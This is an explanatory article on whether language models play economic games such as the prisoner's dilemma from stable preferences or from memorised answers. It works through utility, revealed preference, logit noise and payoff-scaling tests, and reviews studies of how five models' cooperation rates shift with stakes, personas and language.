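# Do language models play economic games from preferences or from fixed answers? Payoff-sensitivity and revealed-preference tests

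## What do these tests ask of a language model?

An economic game is a small decision problem with written rules and numerical payoffs, in which a player's earnings usually depend on someone else's choice as well. Economists have long used these games to study cooperation, fairness and trust among people. In the last few years, researchers have begun giving the same games to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some want to know how these systems would behave as negotiators or buyers, and others hope to use them as cheap substitutes for human subjects.

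The answers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a model cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, the best known of these games. It may do so because it ranks outcomes partly by how much the other player gains. But its training text also discusses the game at length, so it may be repeating the answer that the text associates with the game. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, calls this kind of learned expectation a presumption and worries that it can override the rules the model is given.

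*Preference-driven play* means choices that follow from one stable ranking of outcomes, and so change when the outcomes change in ways that matter to that ranking. A *fixed answer* is a response tied to the type or wording of a game, such as "cooperate" or "split equally", whatever the payoffs are. Choices under a single payoff table cannot distinguish the two. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work for mostly reporting a cooperation rate (the share of decisions in which the model chooses the cooperative action) under just one table, which leaves open whether the rate is a stable property of the model or a result of the particular payoffs used. Researchers can test this by changing the payoffs and checking whether the choices change as a stable ranking would require. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Do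 Language Models Mix?* (2026), for example, models followed the payoffs when they reasoned first and much less when they answered at once.

### The four games

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to an experiment of early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the researchers Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners to make it easier to follow. Each of two players chooses, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs define the game. T is the temptation, which a player earns by defecting on a cooperator; R is the reward that each earns when both cooperate; P is the punishment that each earns when both defect; and S is the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's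 dilemma when T is above R, R above P, and P above S. A common choice of numbers is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

| Points (you, other) | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player who cares only about her own points should therefore defect whatever the other does, but two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

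Many experiments repeat the game, often for ten rounds. Researchers then usually also require that 2R exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. Repetition also gives selfish players a reason to cooperate, since defecting now may bring retaliation later. Some versions state the payoffs as losses. Han and colleagues keep the original story of a criminal interrogation and use penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 for T, R, P and S, so smaller numbers are better.

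In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of points with another. The recipient has no move, so the dictator loses any points she gives away and cannot earn them back.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some points, and if the responder rejects the division, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only points would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer very little.

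In the public goods game, players choose how many of their points to put into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among them. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), each of four players gets 20 points a round, and every player receives 0.4 points for each point in the pot. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 points for each point contributed, while the group gains 0.6.

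### How an experiment on a model runs

The model receives a prompt, a text that contains the rules and payoffs and ends with a question. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models the prisoner's dilemma in the table above. The sample prompt contains two actions with the meaningless labels Option J and Option F, the points for each combination, the number of rounds, the moves so far, and a request for this round's choice. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, called the actions blue and yellow and left out the game's name to keep the models from recognising it. Ong ran the game with its name and the words "cooperate" and "defect", and again as a neutral competition between X and Y.

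A careful experimenter first checks that the model can follow the rules. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo three questions about the format of the task and the consequences of particular choices. They asked each question 25 times, and the model always answered correctly. This check guards against misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that the model uses the payoffs when it chooses, since a student can recite the rules of a game and still play from habit.

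The experimenter then sends the same prompt many times, in separate calls. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, put each of their dictator games to a model 100 times, while Ong ran each condition 20 times. The calls are independent because a model has no memory of an earlier one unless the researcher pastes it into the prompt. In a repeated game, the researcher pastes in the record of past rounds, which is the model's only information about its history with the other player. Horton and colleagues point out an advantage of running separate calls. A person who sees five versions of one question soon notices what the experimenter is varying and may start to answer accordingly, but a model can answer each version without having seen the others.

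How much a model's answers vary from call to call depends on a setting called the sampling temperature. A language model produces text one small unit at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next unit. At temperature 1, the software draws from those probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier options, and at 0 the software always takes the likeliest one, so repeated calls return nearly the same reply. When the model picks between two answers without reasoning first, temperature τ raises the odds between them to the power 1/τ. A model that cooperates in 80 percent of calls at temperature 1 (odds of 4 to 1) would cooperate in about 94 percent at temperature 0.5 (odds of 16 to 1) and about 99 percent at 0.3.

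Cooperation rates measured at different temperatures are not directly comparable, and studies use different temperatures. Chen and colleagues used 0 for their main experiment, Horton and colleagues used 1, and Ong used the default of 1 for GPT-4o but the recommended 0.3 for Mistral-Nemo, a smaller open model. A hundred calls with the same prompt are a hundred draws from one model's distribution of answers to that prompt, not a hundred subjects. More calls can make the p-value smaller, but they don't show whether another wording would have produced the same rate.

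Finally, a person or program has to turn each reply into a move. Gao and Raffo demanded a single letter and repeated the prompt until they got one. Han and colleagues allowed free text, retried up to twice when their software could not read a reply, and recorded a defection after a third failure. Errors from this rule can only lower the measured cooperation rate. Researchers also decide whether the model may reason in writing before it answers. Ong ran every condition with and without written reasoning.

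### Payoffs that nobody pays

Laboratory experiments usually convert points into money at the end of the session so that subjects have something to lose, but a language model receives nothing for the points in its prompt. Gao and Raffo copied the payoffs of an experiment with people but dropped the conversion into currency, on the ground that models need no incentive to play. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) relabelled its points as cents to give the models an incentive to perform well, but the models still received no money. In both studies, the researchers stipulate the payoffs. The model reads that an outcome is worth 3, and the experiment can only examine what the model does with that information.

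How to interpret a model's choice depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. Gao and Raffo told their models to maximise their total points, and Han and colleagues told theirs to minimise their total penalty. A choice made under such an instruction is at least as much evidence of how the model carries out an assigned goal as of any preference of its own. Han and colleagues also gave each model a one-line persona, "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", which can conflict with the goal. Chen and colleagues asked for "solutions that you like most", which leaves more room for a preference, but the same prompt told the model to be a human decision maker, so it may answer in that role. None of these wordings is neutral, so a reader interpreting a cooperation rate should check the stated goal before the payoffs.

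### Utility and revealed preference

Points differ from preferences. Economists describe preferences with *utility*, a number assigned to each outcome so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Utility ranks outcomes without implying anything about pleasure, and it can describe the choices of a firm or a pigeon as readily as those of a person.

A player's utility need not equal her own points. She might value each point for the other player exactly as much as a point for herself. Under the payoffs in the table, if the other player cooperates, cooperating gives her a utility of 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting gives 5 + 0 = 5. If the other player defects, cooperating gives 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting gives 1 + 1 = 2. She therefore cooperates whatever the other player does, and this is not a mistake. When her utilities replace the points, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

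A model with the fixed answer "cooperate" would make the same choices in the same table. A selfish player in a repeated game might also make them, hoping that the other player will cooperate in return. The last round of a game of known length helps somewhat to identify selfishness, because nobody can retaliate afterwards and a purely selfish player should defect. But Affonso concedes that a model could still cooperate in the last round because it does not reason backwards from the end. Defection is also hard to interpret, because the model may rank outcomes only by its own points or may be repeating the standard textbook remark that defection is the dominant strategy.

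Economists can't observe utility directly, so they infer it from behaviour. *Revealed preference* is the inference that a chosen option is preferred to the options that were available and not chosen. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 for consumers, whose purchases are recorded but whose desires are not. It is an obvious tool for studying language models too, because a model's explanation of a choice is more text from the same model and need not describe what produced the choice.

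A single choice reveals little about a model's preferences. Horton and colleagues use a dictator game in which the chooser can take 600 and leave the other player 400, or take 300 and leave the other player 700. Someone who takes the 600 might be selfish, or she might dislike inequality, since the gap between the players is 200 with that option and 400 with the other. Both options total 1,000, so her choice doesn't show whether she cares about the joint payoff. A model could also choose the 600 because that option is listed first, or because the original experiment was in its training data, which Horton and colleagues believe is almost certain. Researchers need more choices with different payoffs to narrow down the explanation.

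### Three ways to change the numbers

*Stakes* are the overall size of the payoffs, which researchers change by multiplying every payoff by the same positive number. Multiplying by ten turns the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the table into 50, 30, 10 and 0. Han and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma with ten multipliers between 0.01 and 1,000. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied the size of the sum in the ultimatum game. In game theory, a multiplied table is the same game in different units, so choices should not change. Han and colleagues find the test attractive because this prediction is definite. They add that it applies only to a player whose whole utility is the stated payoff and whose choices do not depend on how the numbers look.

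A researcher can instead raise only the *temptation* payoff, T. Gao and Raffo's table has T = 4 and Affonso's has T = 5, and the other three payoffs are identical. Raising T from 4 to 5 doubles the gain from betraying a cooperator, from one point to two. Comparing the two studies' cooperation rates would still be a poor test of temptation, because their prompts and models also differ. The test has to use the same model and prompt throughout and vary only T.

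The third change is to the *exchange rate*, or price of giving, which is how much the other player gains for each unit the chooser gives up. Suppose a dictator has 100 points and gives away 30. If each point given up is worth one point to the recipient, the two end with 70 and 30. If it is worth three, they end with 70 and 90. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 25 such decisions, with exchange rates drawn at random. Economists can also test whether a single ranking could have produced all the choices in such a set by checking them against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how nearly the choices satisfy GARP, on a scale from 0 to 1.

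## What would preferences predict, and what would a fixed answer predict?

Suppose that two players each hold x points. Each can keep them or give them up, and if she gives them up, the other player receives 10. They choose once, without seeing each other's choice. Giving up the points counts as cooperating and keeping them as defecting:

| Points (you, other) | Other cooperates | Other defects |
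|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 10 + x |
| **You defect** | 10 + x, 0 | x, x |

In the usual notation, R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma for every x between 0 and 10. At x = 0 a player gives up nothing by cooperating, and at x = 10 she gives up exactly as much as the other player gains. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, gave models this game with x set to each whole number from 0 to 10, and expected cooperation to fall steadily as x rose. How a player should respond to x depends on what she cares about, and is easy to calculate for these payoffs.

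### The switching point

Let a player value each of her own points at 1 and each of the other player's points at a. A selfish player has a = 0, and a player who counts both people's points equally has a = 1. If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives her a utility of 10 + 10a and defecting gives 10 + x. If the other player defects, cooperating gives a(10 + x) and defecting gives x + ax. The difference is the same in both cases:

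utility of cooperating − utility of defecting = 10a − x

So she cooperates exactly when 10a is greater than x, whatever she expects the other player to do. With a = 0.4, she cooperates when x is below 4, defects when x is above 4, and is indifferent when x is 4. The other player gains 10/x points for each point she gives up, so she cooperates when this exchange rate is above 1/a, which is 2.5 here.

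In most prisoner's dilemmas, a player's best choice can depend on what she expects the other player to do. Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the previous section and the same player with a = 0.4. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3a − 2 = −0.8 relative to defecting, so she should defect. Against a defector, it is worth 4a − 1 = 0.6, so she should cooperate. She should therefore cooperate only if she thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is below about 43 percent. If she changed her behaviour after an experimenter raised T alone, the experimenter could not tell whether she was weighing the new payoffs or had revised her guess about the other player. Raising x increases T and P by the same amount, so her guess doesn't affect the calculation.

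Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability d, and that two selfish players will each stop cooperating for good after any defection. Defecting raises a player's payoff by x now and lowers it by 10 − x in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d). Cooperation is therefore worthwhile as long as x is no more than 10d. With d = 0.9, the two players can cooperate up to x = 9. Pal and colleagues told their models that the interaction would last several rounds, so the one-shot switching point is only a benchmark for such experiments, and a switch at x = 4 in their data would not show that a model's a is 0.4.

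### Why multiplying the payoffs should change nothing

Multiplying every payoff in the table by a positive number k changes the difference between cooperating and defecting to k(10a − x), which has the same sign as before. At ten times the stakes, cooperating brings the other player 100 and costs 10x, so the player with a = 0.4 switches when the cost reaches 40, which is still x = 4.

A player's best responses stay the same under a *positive affine transformation*, which multiplies her utilities by a positive number and may add a constant that depends on what the other players do but not on what she does. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) gives an example in dollars. A player's best choices stay the same if all her payoffs are multiplied by 5, and also if she gets 10 extra dollars whenever her opponent plays his third strategy, because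 that bonus doesn't depend on her own choice. If each player's best responses stay the same, so do the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

It is a textbook result that positive affine transformations of payoffs preserve best responses. Tewolde also proves a converse. Among transformations that change each payoff separately, only the positive affine ones preserve best responses in every game. Other changes can still leave behaviour the same in a particular game. For example, raising T from 4 to 5 in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma gives a selfish player no reason to stop defecting. But no theorem guarantees that such a change leaves every player's behaviour the same. Raising x adds points to the outcomes in which the chooser defects, so the amount added depends on her own choice, and her best choice can change.

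The theorem is about utilities, but a prompt contains points, and the difference matters when a player cares about the other player's payoff. Suppose the experimenter gives the other player 5 extra points whenever the chooser defects. For two selfish players this is a permitted transformation, since the other player's own choice doesn't affect whether he gets the bonus. But the chooser's cooperation now brings him a net gain of only 5 points. If a = 0.4, her switching point falls from 4 to 2, so she is right to change her behaviour even though her preferences are the same. Multiplying only one player's points has a similar effect, because it changes the exchange rate between the two players' points. A stakes test therefore has to multiply both players' payoffs by the same number, as Han and colleagues did.

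Even then, the prediction holds only if the player cares only about her points and isn't affected by how the numbers look. The calculation above also assumes that utility is linear in points, so that the hundredth point is worth as much as the first.

The first condition fails if something in the prompt matters to the player but does not grow with the payoffs. Han and colleagues point to the criminal interrogation story and the line assigning a persona, which stay the same at every scale. Suppose that being told "You are cooperative" makes cooperating worth one extra unit of utility. The difference becomes k(10a − x) + 1, and the switching point, measured in the original units, becomes 10a + 1/k. With a = 0.4, the switching point is 5 at the ordinary stakes and 4.1 at ten times the stakes. At one tenth of the stakes it is 14, so the player cooperates over the whole range from 0 to 10. She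 fails the stakes test even though she follows one stable ranking of outcomes.

Linearity can fail as well. Imagine a player with a = 0.4 who stops caring about her own points once she has 20. At x = 6 and ordinary stakes she never has more than 16 points, so the limit doesn't matter and she defects. At ten times the stakes, defecting gets her 160 points against a cooperator or 60 against a defector, but points above 20 are worthless to her, so she does better by cooperating in both cases. A sum of money large enough to change someone's life could have this kind of effect on a person. There is less reason to expect it in a language model playing for points that nobody pays out, unless the model is imitating a person for whom the sum would be large. With some curved utilities, scaling the payoffs doesn't change the player's choices. For example, if she values the square root of each person's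 points, multiplying all payoffs by k multiplies all her utilities by the square root of k.

The prediction about stakes does not require the simple form of altruism used here. Suppose a player cares about her own points but subtracts 0.4 for each point of difference between her score and the other player's. She defects if she expects the other player to defect, but if she expects cooperation, she cooperates up to about x = 6.7. Her response to temptation therefore depends on her expectations, unlike that of the player with a = 0.4. But multiplying all payoffs by the same number multiplies her utilities by that number too, so with the same expectations she should make the same choices at all stakes. Researchers can therefore test for a reaction to stakes without knowing which of these preferences a model might have, but a response to temptation is hard to interpret without some idea of the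 model's preferences.

### A stable player who makes mistakes

So far the player has always chosen the better option. Language models usually produce a mixture of answers to the same prompt, so a realistic prediction has to include some randomness. A common way to do this is the *logit rule*, under which the player is more likely to choose the better option the larger its advantage:

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(10a − x)))

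The number b measures how closely she follows her utilities. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and as b grows her choices approach those of the perfect chooser in the earlier examples. Unlike in many games, applying the rule here requires no assumption about what she expects the others to do, because the advantage of cooperating is 10a − x whatever they do.

Take a = 0.4, x = 2 and b = 0.5. Cooperating has an advantage of 2, and the player cooperates with probability 0.73. At one tenth of the stakes the advantage is only 0.2, and the probability falls to 0.52. At ten times the stakes it is above 0.99. Her preferences are the same in all three cases, but she makes fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. The table gives her cooperation rate for other values of x:

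| Stakes | x = 0 | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 6 | x = 8 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Ten times | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.50 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Multiplying the stakes by k raises the odds of cooperating to the power k, just as dividing the sampling temperature by k does when the answer is one word.

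A change in the cooperation rate when the stakes change is therefore not enough to reject stable preferences. The direction of the change is more informative. As the stakes rise, a logit player's rate moves away from 50 percent, towards 100 percent if she prefers to cooperate and towards 0 if she prefers to defect, and never crosses 50 percent. If a model cooperates in 30 percent of calls at low stakes and 80 percent at high stakes, and the difference is too large to be chance, a logit player with linear utility could not have produced the results.

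This test applies to one prompt at a time, because an average over several prompts can cross 50 percent even when the rate for each prompt does not. Suppose that cooperating has an advantage of 1 point under two wordings and a disadvantage of 3 points under a third, with b = 0.5 for all three. The average cooperation rate is about 48 percent at ordinary stakes and 66 percent at ten times the stakes. The same limit applies to Han and colleagues' headline rates, which pool five languages and four combinations of personas.

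People do not necessarily become more accurate in proportion to the stakes. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) tests a logit model in which all players choose noisily and expect others to do the same. In the two-player, two-option games it uses, the model predicts that behaviour will change with the size of the payoffs even though the Nash equilibria stay the same. The paper reports little support for that prediction. This may be because people judge a payoff difference relative to the other numbers in the game, in which case a noisy player's cooperation rate would stay flat as the stakes rise. Stable preferences with noise could therefore produce either a flat rate or one that moves away from 50 percent. A rate that crosses 50 percent needs another explanation, such as a part of the prompt that does not scale with the payoffs.

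### A player swayed by the look of the numbers

Furlong and Opfer (2009), in *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation*, found that people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs were in cents rather than dollars. Raising the reward from 3¢ to 300¢ increased cooperation, but raising it from 3¢ to $3, the same amount, did not. They suggest that players compare the bare numbers and perceive them on a roughly logarithmic scale. The logarithm of 3 is 68 percent of the logarithm of 5, while the logarithm of 300 is 92 percent of the logarithm of 500, so writing the payoffs in cents would make the reward for mutual cooperation look closer to the temptation to defect.

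The finding has not replicated well. Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, first repeated the comparison under the usual conditions of an economics laboratory, with real payments and other subjects as partners. Opening-round cooperation was 57.8 percent with the larger numbers and 65.4 percent with the smaller ones, a difference opposite to the original one but not statistically significant. They then used the original software, in which subjects played 80 rounds against a computer that copied their previous move. Cooperation was 64 percent with the larger numbers and 56 percent with the smaller ones among paid subjects, and 42 and 33 percent among unpaid subjects. Both differences were in the original direction but neither was significant, though with 47 paid and 52 unpaid subjects the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The original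 difference was much larger, from under 10 percent to around 30.

A player who follows this rule is a useful comparison for language models, which receive the payoffs only as numerals. Suppose she cooperates whenever the logarithm of R is more than 90 percent of the logarithm of T. In the table at the start of this section, she would switch at about x = 2.9. At ten times the stakes she would switch at about x = 6.7, and at one tenth of the stakes, where R = 1 and its logarithm is 0, she would defect for every x above 0. At ordinary stakes she responds to rising temptation just as a partial altruist would, so an experimenter who varied only x would mistake her for one, but could tell them apart by also changing the stakes.

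Her rule is only one example, and reactions to how numbers look can also go the other way. Kagel and Schley cite research in which people rated two televisions as further apart in quality when they were scored 704 and 903 than when they were scored 7 and 9. If larger numbers make a gap seem bigger, multiplying the payoffs should make defection look more tempting. The same multiplication might therefore move different models in opposite directions, each for superficial reasons.

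### The predictions side by side

The next table shows what five players would do in the one-shot game if they made no mistakes. The last column extends x past the range of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Player | All payoffs multiplied by the same number | x rises from 0 to 10 | x rises above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (a = 0) | No change | Defects at every x above 0 | Defects |
| Partial altruist (a = 0.4) | No change | Switches to defecting at x = 4 | Defects |
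| Maximiser of the total (a = 1) | No change | Cooperates up to x = 10 | Switches to defecting |
| Fixed cooperator | No change | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Swayed by the look of the numbers | Switching point moves | Switches to defecting at about x = 2.9 | Defects |

Passing the stakes test is weak evidence of preferences, because a model that always cooperates also passes it perfectly. Failing is more informative, because it shows that the model's choices respond to something other than a linear utility over the stated points. That something could be a persona, a story or the length of the numerals.

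A model's choices can conflict with a stable ranking if the model ignores a change that matters to that ranking or reacts to one that doesn't. The same model can do both. It might cooperate at every x when the payoffs are whole numbers, and defect at every x when the experimenter divides them all by 100. An experiment that varied only x would find that the model always cooperates or always defects, depending on the units. To rule out both failures, researchers need to vary x at several levels of stakes and check whether the switching point stays the same.

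It is harder to tell whether a model has ignored a change that matters, because which changes matter depends on the preferences attributed to it. Any player with a above 1 cooperates at every x up to 10, as a fixed cooperator would, and a selfish player defects at every x above 0, as would a player who had memorised "defect". Giving the same answer across this range therefore does not prove that the answer is fixed. A constant rate between 0 and 100 percent is more suspicious, because under the logit rule the rate falls as x rises unless b is 0, in which case it is exactly 50 percent. A model that cooperates in 70 percent of calls at every x doesn't fit any value of a, and looks more like a model with two stored answers, one of which comes up more often.

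Payoffs outside the usual range separate some of these cases. At x = 12, a player who cooperates gives up 12 points and the other player gains 10. Both players get 10 points if they both cooperate and 12 if they both defect. A player who maximises the total now defects, while the fixed cooperator still cooperates. A player who cooperates from preference must value the other's points at more than 1.2 times her own at x = 12, and more than ten times her own at x = 100. No single value of x rules out every possible a, but the preferences needed to explain continued cooperation soon become implausible. At x = −2, cooperating earns the chooser 2 points more than defecting and also benefits the other player. Even a selfish player should then cooperate, so a model that still defects is probably repeating an answer.

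These extreme tables have their own weakness, because they are no longer prisoner's dilemmas and a model could recognise this and retrieve a different answer. If it had learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and otherwise to take whichever option gives it more points, it would switch at x = 10, just like the maximiser of the total. A switching point inside the prisoner's dilemma range is harder to explain this way, particularly if it moves as preferences require. Suppose a model switches at x = 4 when cooperation brings the other player 10 points. If this reflects a weight of 0.4 on the other player's points, the model should switch at x = 8 when cooperation brings 20. At x = 6 it should therefore defect in the first table and cooperate in the second, although both are prisoner's dilemmas and a fixed answer for that game would be the same in both.

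## What happens when all the stakes are raised or lowered together?

If a player cares only about points, multiplying every payoff by the same number should leave her choices unchanged. Han and colleagues gave five commercial models the prisoner's dilemma at ten levels of stakes, and cooperation changed in all five. The change was small in Claude Haiku 4.5 and very large in Grok 4.20, which cooperated in 27 percent of its decisions at the lowest stakes and up to 91 percent at higher ones. The direction of the change differed between models, and some of the largest changes came where the penalties in the prompt first exceeded 1.

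### One game at ten scales

The smallest multiplier, 0.01, turns the ordinary penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 into 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1. The largest, 1,000, turns them into 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000. T is 0 at every scale, so only the other three penalties change.

Each model played against a copy of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, with all four pairings of the cooperative and selfish personas. Neither player was told the other's persona. Han and colleagues ran ten games for each combination of language, pairing and multiplier, for a total of 2,000 games per model and 10,000 overall. Every game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this information from the start. These figures come from the accepted version of the paper, which differs in its models and conclusions from the first preprint, *More at Stake*.

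The models answered almost immediately. One model used about 80,000 output tokens (the units in which models read and write text) for 40,000 decisions, or about two per decision, which left no room for written reasoning. The results may therefore not apply to models that reason first, which followed the payoffs more closely in *Do Language Models Mix?*.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study by several of the same researchers, multiplied the payoffs by 0.1, 1 and 10 for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, in English and Vietnamese. As the payoffs shrank, GPT-4o defected more and Mistral Large defected less, while Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. In Vietnamese at the lowest stakes, Claude appeared to be trying to increase its penalties, as if it had misread the small numbers.

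### How much cooperation changed

The table gives cooperation rates, in percent, from the larger experiment. Each model's rate at each multiplier comes from 200 games, and the last column is the plain average of the five models' rates.

| Multiplier | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 47.6 | 27.4 | 47.7 |
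| 0.1 | 37.9 | 54.0 | 69.4 | 49.4 | 44.0 | 50.9 |
| 0.25 | 37.1 | 64.4 | 87.2 | 45.5 | 81.5 | 63.1 |
| 0.5 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 43.2 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 57.6 | 77.4 | 41.6 | 80.9 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 63.7 | 71.0 | 42.7 | 91.0 | 62.6 |
| 5 | 42.4 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 41.9 | 85.5 | 61.5 |
| 10 | 43.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 42.2 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| 100 | 40.7 | 66.3 | 73.4 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.1 |
| 1,000 | 40.1 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 41.1 | 86.5 | 60.2 |

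Claude's rate stays between 37.1 and 45.2 percent, a range of 8.1 points. The range is 9.5 points for Qwen3, 19.0 for Gemini, 24.3 for GPT and 63.6 for Grok.

Even if the multiplier had no effect, noise would make the ten measured rates differ, so their range would be above zero. Judging by the width of its confidence intervals, Claude's ten rates would span roughly 5 points by chance alone. Han and colleagues therefore used a permutation test, in which they shuffled the games' multiplier labels and recalculated the ten rates and their range. If the multiplier made no difference, the range under the true labels would look like the ranges under shuffled labels. They shuffled the labels of whole games because the twenty decisions within a game depend on each other, and treating them as independent would make chance variation look too small.

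They repeated this 2,000 times for each model. For GPT, Gemini, Qwen3 and Grok, no shuffle produced a range as large as the true one, so the p-value is the smallest that 2,000 shuffles allow, 1/2001 or about 0.0005. For Claude it is 0.0025, which means that four of the 2,000 shuffles produced a range at least as large as the true one.

The multiplier therefore almost certainly affects all five models, though perhaps half of Claude's range is noise. The researchers also repeated the experiment for Gemini at four of the multipliers, and the new rates differed from the old by 0.2 to 3.8 points. These differences are small compared with Gemini's range of 19 points, but the researchers did not repeat it for the other models.

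### Movements that cancel out

Average cooperation across the five models varies by only 15.4 points, while the individual models vary by 24.9 points on average, because their changes partly cancel out. Between the multipliers 0.01 and 5, GPT's cooperation rises by 24 points while Gemini's falls by 10 and Qwen3's by 6. Six of the ten pairs of models have negatively correlated curves.

Grok accounts for much of the remaining change. When Han and colleagues excluded it from their analysis of averages by model, language and multiplier, they no longer detected a common effect of the multiplier (p = 0.33), although each of the other four models still changed. A separate analysis of individual games did find a pooled effect without Grok. Either way, the models show no typical response to stakes that researchers could attribute to language models in general.

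Opposite trends can also cancel out within a model when its rates in different languages are averaged. Claude's cooperation falls in French from 65 percent at the smallest multiplier to 40 percent at the largest, but rises in English from 35 to 46 percent, and its combined rate in the table barely changes with the stakes. The rates for single languages are noisier, since each rests on 40 games, but the range in French is 31 points, almost four times the range of the combined rates. Grok's rate in English varies even more, from 14 to 100 percent.

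Comparisons between languages have a further problem. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but instruct the model to maximise its reward. The researchers kept this inconsistency from an earlier set of prompts, and therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts. Because the inconsistency is the same at every multiplier, it cannot by itself create an effect of stakes within a language. It could still change how a model responds to larger numbers, since a model that treated the penalties as rewards would try to maximise them.

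### When "selfish" models cooperate more

Half of the players in every condition had the cooperative persona and half had the selfish one. Han and colleagues published each model's average cooperation rate and the gap between the two personas. The table shows each persona's rate, calculated from these figures, in percent for five of the ten multipliers.

| Model and persona | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1,000 |
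|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, cooperative | 30 | 26 | 47 | 54 | 51 |
| Claude, selfish | 51 | 50 | 27 | 36 | 30 |
| GPT, cooperative | 35 | 49 | 65 | 55 | 70 |
| GPT, selfish | 52 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 60 |
| Gemini, cooperative | 62 | 41 | 93 | 89 | 80 |
| Gemini, selfish | 96 | 98 | 81 | 65 | 57 |
| Qwen3, cooperative | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen3, selfish | 93 | 96 | 86 | 77 | 69 |
| Grok, cooperative | 5 | 23 | 68 | 65 | 75 |
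| Grok, selfish | 50 | 65 | 95 | 97 | 98 |

At the multipliers 0.01 and 0.1, no penalty in the prompt is larger than 1, and all five models cooperate more under the selfish persona. From 0.25 upwards, at least one penalty exceeds 1, and Claude and Gemini instead cooperate more under the cooperative persona, by 21 and 22 points on average. The difference between personas nearly disappears in GPT. Qwen3 and Grok cooperate more under the selfish persona at every multiplier.

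The story in the prompt may explain why a model would interpret the personas in reverse. In a criminal interrogation, "cooperative" could mean loyal to the other suspect or helpful to the police. Han and colleagues think Qwen3 and Grok most likely adopt the second meaning. But this ambiguity exists at every scale, so it does not explain why Claude and Gemini would change their interpretation when the penalties grow.

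Claude's overall cooperation rate also hides large, opposite changes under different personas. Between 0.1 and 0.25, the overall rate changes by less than one point, but cooperation rises by 21 points under the cooperative persona and falls by 23 under the selfish one.

If a persona's weight in the decision stays fixed while the payoffs grow, even a player with stable preferences can fail the stakes test, but the persona's influence should fade gradually. Claude's change is abrupt. Raising the multiplier tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, changes the gap between its personas by only 2 points, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.25 changes the gap by 44. After a further 4,000-fold increase, to 1,000, the gap is within a point of its value at 0.25. With a gradual fade, the gap should already have narrowed at 0.1 and should have kept changing after 0.25.

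The location of the jump suggests the model reacts to how the numbers look. Numbers between 0 and 1 may resemble probabilities or shares more than penalties, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### Could a stable but noisy player produce these curves?

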